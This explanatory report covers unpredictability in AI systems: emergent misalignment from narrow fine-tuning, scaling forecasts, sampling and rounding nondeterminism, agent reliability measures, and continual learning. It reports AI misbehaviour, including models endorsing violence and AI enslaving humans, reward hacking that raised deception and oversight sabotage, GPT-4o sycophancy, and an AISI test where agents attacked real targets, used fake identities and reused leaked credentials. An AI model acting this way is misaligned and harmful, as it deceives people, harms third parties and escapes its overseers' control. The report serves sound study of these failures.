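One would expect this behaviour from systems that pursue a score and not the purpose behind it. The investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of which part of their training caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators of such incidents to answer, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misconduct and whether it appeared suddenly. The incident also surprised people who study AI risk for a living. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

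### Emergent misalignment

In these examples, the unwanted behaviour at least resembles something that training rewarded. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025. They fine-tuned two models on 6,000 coding examples: GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. As The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes, every example contained code with security flaws and no warning to the user about them. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code.

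Some of the answers recommended violence or said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in these tests, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian news report on the study's later publication in *Nature*. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was 50%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

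*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the code was insecure but the request gave an educational reason for it, which suggests that the apparent intention mattered and not just the flawed code. However, the educational reason did not fully prevent the effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that some misaligned answers returned when the researchers added an instruction saying that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. The instruction did not ask for bad behaviour, and the original model gave no misaligned answers when it received the same instruction.

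The effect does not depend on code either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three different seeds. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice produced broad misalignment in every domain, whereas correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

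Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, so the model never saw an example of bad advice. Rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment. They suggest that a numerical reward carries too little information to teach a whole character, so training may be strengthening one that the model already contains. However, reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

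Later experiments have found similar rates with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 unrelated prompts with eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. These figures don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use, because researchers often pick questions likely to draw out bad answers. The figures also depend on how the answers are marked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when different automated judges scored the same outputs, or when the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned changed. It adds that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

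Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to their summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), those researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Judging an outcome on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so a developer planning a coding assistant would have been even less likely to test for it.

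Once developers know about the problem, they can largely reverse it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But a model that behaves well on the usual test questions may still be misaligned on others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model passed the standard tests. When the researchers added an instruction about coding, which made the questions look more like the original training data, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often, although still only 0.41% of the time. Without the instruction the rate was about 0.04%, which is low enough that a test of 1,000 answers would find no misaligned ones about two times in three.

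Ideally, developers would detect such side effects before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that estimates them from the training data without fine-tuning the model. Filters that looked for keywords or suspicious meanings detected no risk, while the new method correctly predicted that certain hidden behaviours would become more common. It predicted the size of the increase less well. In one case it predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%. On the two models for which the paper gives timings, the method took less than a third of the computing time of training. It could be useful as a quick warning, but a developer could not quote its output as an expected rate.

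### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

One result of training that developers can forecast quite well is a language model's average loss, its error at predicting text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. Developers estimate the other five numbers by training smaller models. If *α* is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term. The first term, *e*, stays the same however large the model gets.

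But users want a model that can do their accounts or answer legal questions, and the formula has no term for either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or was too noisy to read. The set-up also mattered. One common-sense test showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

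Some researchers argue that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way we score a task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) explains that a jump on one metric can be smooth on another. Suppose a task requires ten correct digits in a row, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so it gets the whole number right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Someone who scored each digit would see gradual progress and could have forecast the jump that appears when only complete answers count.

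This reply is good but incomplete. The jump still matters to users, since a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account. To forecast the jump, the developer must have thought of the task beforehand and found a way to award partial credit. Better scoring also does not smooth every curve, and Lourie and colleagues cite breakthroughs that remain "stubbornly emergent" under a different metric. They add that their finding describes current practice and that better techniques may improve it.

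The seed can affect whether a sudden jump happens at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. Depending on the seeds, a chart of performance against size could show either a leap or a gentle slope. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sudden, random gains during training, even though the loss fell smoothly throughout. It used language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

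The average over seeds can then be far from the result of every run. If three runs in ten reach 90% and the other seven stay at 10%, the average is 34%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the chance of success rose with size, so a large model may succeed at simple tasks whatever the seed. Its success at harder tasks may still depend on the seed, but training costs make it impractical to repeat the largest runs ten times to find out.

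Researchers disagree about how much a model's average loss determines its abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that models with equal loss gain the same abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities in advance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. If the first view is right, a developer can learn what a new model will be able to do by studying an existing one with the same loss, but not if the new model has a lower loss than any before it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts are often reliable when researchers control the whole training process but frequently fail in realistic conditions, where developers build models in different ways.

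### Looking inside the model

If testing and extrapolation cannot show what a model has learned, a developer might examine the model itself. Interpretability research tries to do this by relating a network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input, to concepts that people recognise.

Wang and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them to see which changed the model's behaviour. Ten had strong effects. Strengthening the most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment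 in the fine-tuned models.

In their study, the feature's activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones and sometimes rose before the models' answers showed anything wrong, so it could serve as an early warning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web pages most closely associated with these features repeatedly told stories of villains and domination. This supports the idea that the character was present before fine-tuning. A model's activations before fine-tuning also appear to carry information about the outcome. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used them to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

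This kind of warning works best for a fault that somebody has already seen. Wang and colleagues start with a known behaviour and a way of measuring it, then look for the features behind it. A developer in early 2025, before anyone had reported emergent misalignment, would not have known to look for a toxic persona in a coding assistant.

It is also unclear how far explanations found on familiar inputs hold for new ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that patterns in a model's internals on familiar data predicted which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data, even when the model did not rely on those patterns to carry out the rule. But when the researchers disabled parts of a model, the effect on familiar data was only weakly related to the effect on new data. An experiment on familiar data may therefore misidentify the parts that matter on new data.

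Some explanations may have little to do with what a model has learned. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders yield plausible-looking features even in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts when the model will fail on new kinds of data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety". It reports that features derived from text alone also responded to images of the same things, but warns against inferring too much from this. A developer can now check a new model for known warning signs such as the toxic persona, but a clean result does not rule out a fault that nobody has described yet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*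 (2026) still calls detecting failures of generalisation a significant challenge for current methods.

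## Why can the same system act differently on the same task, and by how much?

Even a developer who knew exactly what a language model had learned might see it answer the same request in different ways. The model's parameters stay the same between requests, but its answers can vary because of how the software picks words, rounding in the arithmetic, or changes in whatever the system is connected to.

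### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z_i* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

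| Next action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then usually picks a token at random, weighted by probability, which engineers call sampling. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and checks which token's range the number falls in. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 means looking up the order, a number from there to 0.839 means escalating, and so on. The same message from the same customer would lead to a denial about one time in fifty.

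The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator. If the developer fixes its seed, as one can in training, and the probabilities stay the same, the software picks the same tokens again. Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. If the software kept only the three most likely actions, the agent could not deny the request at this step.

The software can also skip the random draw and always take the most likely token. This is what a temperature of zero means in practice, since the formula itself would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal note that text produced this way can become repetitive, so making the output more repeatable can also make it worse.

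### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

The same request often gets different answers even without a random draw, because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds along the way. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total is also rounded to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

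Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does a vast number of additions for every token. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals, though the exact sum is zero.

This explains why the order matters, but not why it changes between requests. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it, because repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result to the last bit, and the operations needed to run a language model don't normally depend on which core finishes first.

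The lab attributes the variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. To keep all its cores busy, it divides long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user can see or control the whole set.

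To measure the effect, the lab sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When the lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

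Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but rounding can also affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. One model's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups when the model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation was zero.

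AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point between set-ups, although the text of more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% differed. A developer who compares two models on a small test could still mistake a change of hardware for an improvement.

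The paper also shows how a tiny error can change the word a model picks. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable word, even if it leads by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Near-ties like this were common in reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before answering. Every later step then builds on the changed word.

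*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities directly on four models and several types of chip. Rounding noticeably changed probabilities that were between 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly affected those close to 0 or 1. So this kind of variation mostly arises when no option is close to certain.

For the same reason, a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same action when the temperature is above zero. In the customer-service example, suppose rounding raises the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.647. Any random draw between those two numbers now leads to a different action, which would happen in about one in a hundred requests even with the same seed.

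### What repeatability costs

Making a model's answers repeatable slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, an increase of about 62%. The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the two faster repeatable versions of SGLang. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat an answer sampled at a higher temperature.

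That version did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it needed further changes for models spread across more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Yuan and colleagues instead reduced the rounding errors. Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they stored the parameters in 16 bits but calculated in 32. This needed 34% less memory than using 32 bits for everything, and fewer than 3.4% of answers then differed between set-ups. Their method makes a changed word much less likely, but it doesn't remove the cause, as fixing the order of additions does.

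Developers who run their own models can therefore remove this source of variation if they accept slower answers. Those who use a provider's model usually depend on the provider to remove it.

But a repeatable system can still be wrong or, like the frozen loan model, surprise its developer. Suppose the bank adds a fully repeatable chatbot that misreads a clause about early repayment. The chatbot will give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks in the same words.

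A repeatable chatbot gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, so the bank's testers learn more by wording a question five different ways than by repeating it five times.

### How small differences grow in an agent

When a chatbot picks a different word, the sentence usually changes only slightly, but an agent's words can also set off actions. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes some output, the software turns it into an action such as a database query, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Once two runs have taken different actions, they may have different information, so even a perfectly repeatable model can respond differently.

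At temperature 1, two runs of the customer-service agent pick the same first action with probability 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or about 47%. If the agent had to make five choices as open as this one, the two runs would match on all five only about 2% of the time. At temperature 0.5, they would match on all five about 26% of the time. In real agents, one token often has nearly all the probability, so two runs diverge less often per token than in this example, but a long task gives them many more chances to diverge. Runs that diverge can still end in the same correct refund.

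Other differences come from outside the model, such as a changed web page or a database timeout, and fixing the random seed does not prevent them. To reproduce a run exactly, the developer has to record everything the agent received, including documents and tool results, and feed it back at the same points. This helps in investigating a failure, but it does not make the next customer's case predictable, because that case will involve live data.

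Behaviour can also drift within a single long session. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative or declared emotional attachment to users during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting their length.

### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

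They ran each task five times and set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any variation would come from something other than sampling. The reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran on their providers' defaults, so their results may also vary because of sampling.

The team divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them in twelve ways.

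| Dimension | What the team did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes remained inconsistent for all models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Average confidence became more accurate, but models improved at flagging their own failures only on τ-bench |
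| Safety | Had GPT-4o check records of the runs for broken rules and serious errors | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The measure of outcome consistency starts from *p*, the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. The variance of a success-or-failure result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

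$$C = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has *p* = 0.8, so its consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the measure is designed to score consistency separately from ability. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of consistency on any single task. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time and so appear perfectly consistent.

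Another common measure is pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all eight runs succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Some benchmarks instead report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same agent over eight runs, this is almost 100%. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep one that works, but not an airline whose agent acts on every customer's first request.

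The 43% figure applies if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its average chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task is 90%. Its consistency is 1, compared with 0.64 for the first agent. A developer can find the task it always fails and send such cases to a person.

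Across the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

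The results on confidence are mixed. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task, and succeeds in 70% of them, is right on average, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. On GAIA, newer models had become better at judging their overall success rate but not at spotting their own failures. On τ-bench, they had become better at spotting failures, but all the agents were still severely overconfident, although newer Claude models did somewhat better.

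The team left safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents perform, and they tested each with only one scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and passes on results). GPT-4o's safety judgments may be unreliable, and other researchers might choose different measures. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, where a higher temperature sometimes improves accuracy.

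The slow progress on GAIA also needs careful interpretation because its tasks use the live web. Some of the variation may come from changed pages or failed searches rather than from the models, though these failures still affect users.

The paper distinguishes reliability from ability because current agents are far from perfect, so it matters whether their failures are predictable or random. It accepts the objection that the two are the same for an agent that never fails, since such an agent is also perfectly consistent. It also accepts that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas wants different ones each time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

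### Rare conduct that a few runs can miss

Five runs may show that an agent sometimes fails to book a flight, but something it does rarely can easily not happen in any of them. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had run a cybersecurity test 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

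In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Business Standard, *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*). It created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer rejected it, and according to Scientific American, the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If every run independently had that chance of unsanctioned action, a tester who did five runs would see none 65% of the time, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For conduct that occurs in one run in 122, five runs would miss it 96% of the time, and the tester would need about 365. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the rate, which is the rule of three rearranged.

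The 8.2% is an average over seven models, not the rate for any one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with incidents were Mythos 5's. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that Mythos 5 had 43 runs in total. If that is right, its rate was about 21%, and a set of five runs would show no incident 31% of the time. The other six models would have averaged about 13 runs each. A model with a true rate of 21% would have no incidents in 13 runs about one time in twenty, so 13 runs without one are only modest evidence that a model behaves better than Mythos 5.

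The runs were also not fully independent. Business Standard reports that one agent left account credentials behind, and agents in later runs found and reused them. One such run can make others more likely, so the calculations are only approximate.

These rates also do not apply to ordinary use, because AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse for hacking. It did this to measure what the models could do.

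Behaviour that is rare across a set of tests may be common in a particular situation. AISI researchers later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often claimed without valid grounds that the targets were part of the simulation. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Running an ordinary customer-service task hundreds of times would probably not have revealed this behaviour, because the agent would never have had the chance to attack anyone.

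## What changes when a system keeps learning after delivery or controls a robot?

Running a test hundreds of times helps only if every run uses the same system. If a system keeps learning after delivery, each update replaces the tested model with a slightly different one. Even with frozen parameters, a robot can come to differ from the system that was tested, because its joints wear and the objects around it change.

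### How later learning makes a test out of date

Engineers call learning after delivery continual learning. The two-question loan model shows how it can go wrong. That model fitted its records perfectly with a weight of 1 for a long-held job and 0 for owning a home. Suppose the bank starts using the model and lets it keep learning, with the same training step and learning rate of 0.1.

The next four loans to come due all belong to tenants with long-held jobs, and all four default. A tenant's score is simply the job weight, and the target for a defaulter is 0, so each training step cuts the weight by a fifth:

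$$1 \rightarrow 0.8 \rightarrow 0.64 \rightarrow 0.512 \rightarrow 0.41$$

After the fourth default, tenants with long-held jobs score below the 0.5 needed for approval, so the model refuses them. It also refuses homeowners with long-held jobs because their score depends on the same weight, even though none of them has ever defaulted. The test result was correct for the model the developer delivered but is wrong for the updated model.

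Losing an earlier skill in this way is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because old and new cases share parameters, and each training step adjusts those parameters using only the errors in the current batch. A common remedy is to mix old records into the new batches. That would work here, since a weight of 0 for the job and 1 for the home fits both the old borrowers and the new ones. But the developer must have kept the old records, and mixing them in protects only the skills they cover.

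Nobody can now score above 0.41, so the bank's model refuses every applicant. People who get no loan can't show that they would have repaid it, so no new record will ever raise the weights again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions influence the data it later learns from. A real lender would notice if it stopped lending altogether, but it might not notice if its model stopped lending to one group, such as self-employed people. The bank would then stop finding out whether they repay, and its data would never contradict the model.

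The developer could retest after every update, but it may take two years to find out whether a loan is repaid. If the model updates every night, it will have changed about 730 times by then. Missed first payments give an earlier signal, but a test that uses them measures early trouble rather than default. It is more practical to let a copy of the model learn, test the copy, and swap it in only if it passes. The bank's customers then always deal with a frozen version, but the model adapts more slowly.

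### Trying actions with unknown results

The bank could break its feedback loop by lending to a few people the model would refuse. If the model would refuse 1,000 applicants a month, the bank might approve 50 of them at random. If 20 of those 50 default owing €4,000 each, the information costs the bank €80,000, less the interest the other 30 pay.

Reinforcement learning involves this trade-off all the time. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time when it picks up cups by the rim, and it failed the one time it tried the handle. Even if the handle works 90% of the time, one robot in ten would fail on its first try, and a robot that always repeats its most successful action would never try the handle again. Developers therefore make the learner sometimes try actions with uncertain results, which they call exploration.

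The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action a fixed share of the time. At 5%, a robot that chooses an action every second takes about 180 random actions an hour. This unpredictability is deliberate. In a simulator, a random action uses only computing time, but in a kitchen it could make the robot drop a kettle. Developers can switch exploration off before delivery or limit it to actions they judge harmless, but then the robot learns nothing about the excluded actions, some of which may be better.

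### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating users' racially and politically charged messages and eventually producing its own. Microsoft took it offline within a day. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot's ability to comment.

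Tay is weaker evidence of live learning going wrong than its fame suggests. A program that repeats whatever people type can publish slurs without changing any of its parameters. The messages Tay composed itself fit the learning explanation better, though the news reports don't establish how it came to write them. The reports do show that some users wanted it to fail. A developer who lets the public teach a system has to expect hostile users, and testing with cooperative ones won't reveal how the system will behave with them.

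OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also went wrong partly because of user feedback, but GPT-4o was not learning while people used it. OpenAI collected feedback, trained a new version, tested it and then released it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried too hard to please. It flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

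OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, using invented numbers, the main signal might give 0.8 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.5 to one that agrees, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correction scores 0.72 overall and the agreement 0.58. If the weights become equal and both signals' scores stay the same, the correction gets 0.60 and the agreement 0.70, so training now favours agreeing.

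Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model also did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. That response was poor evidence about sycophancy, because people who enjoy agreement will reward it in training and approve of it again in a trial. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

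OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company's explanation of the cause is an early assessment and doesn't isolate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Other developers can learn more from the recovery, which was quick because OpenAI still had the old version. The developer of a continually learning system would need to save copies along the way, and restoring one would also discard anything useful the system had learned since.

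### A frozen model that keeps notes

A frozen model can seem to learn if the software around it stores notes and adds them to later inputs. For example, the bank's chatbot might record that a customer is self-employed and then give different advice the following week. Its parameters are the same, but its input now includes the note.

A stored note is easier to correct than a change in the parameters, because the developer can read the note and delete it. One customer's notes also need not affect anyone else. Training on an experience may slightly alter millions of parameters, and nobody can find and remove those changes so simply.

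Testing is still a problem because results from new conversations may not apply to a customer with two years of notes. OpenAI reports that user memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Notes that several users or agents share are riskier. In AISI's test, for example, agents reused account credentials that an earlier agent had left behind.

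### What changes when the system has a body

Marino and Tamburrini expected that household robots would need to learn because homes vary too much for fixed rules. Robots also measure some of these differences poorly.

Suppose a camera locates a cup with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3 mm, and the robot's gripper can tolerate 6 mm either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot misses about 5% of the time. A dirty lens that increases the typical error to 4 mm raises the miss rate to 13%. Wear that loosens the shoulder of an 80 cm arm by half a degree moves the hand by 7 mm, which is more than the gripper can tolerate. Delay also adds error. A hand travelling at half a metre per second moves 5 cm in the tenth of a second a controller might need to react to an image.

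Contact is harder still, because a small difference can decide between holding an object and dropping it. To hold a cup between two fingers, friction on both sides must at least equal the cup's weight:

$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

Here *F* is the force each finger applies, *μ* describes how well the surfaces grip, *m* is the cup's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5 when the cup is dry, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If water reduces *μ* to 0.3, the minimum rises to 4.9 newtons. A robot that presses with 4 newtons per finger will therefore drop cups of this kind when they are wet, even though it holds them when they are dry.

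At one attempt a minute, a million practice attempts would take nearly two years, so developers often train robots in simulators. The simulator needs a value for *μ* and for everything else that affects the task. If it gives every cup the dry value and rewards a gentle grip, the robot will learn to press with about 3 newtons and will drop wet cups in a real kitchen. Engineers call such differences the simulation-to-reality gap. They can narrow it by varying the simulated conditions, for instance by changing *μ* at random between 0.3 and 0.8. The robot then learns to press with about 5 newtons, which may crush a paper cup if the simulation included no paper cups. A million successful simulated attempts would be strong evidence about cups in the simulator, but applying the rule of three to them wouldn't give a valid limit on the failure rate in a real kitchen.

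So the developer needs real trials as well. Suppose a robot with a learned policy, the rule that turns its sensor readings into actions, loads a dishwasher correctly in 18 of 20 trials. An exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 68% to 99%. A second policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 has an interval from 46% to 88%, so these trials don't establish which is better. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%. But a hundred trials with one dishwasher and one set of plates are weak evidence of how well the robot would do in another kitchen.

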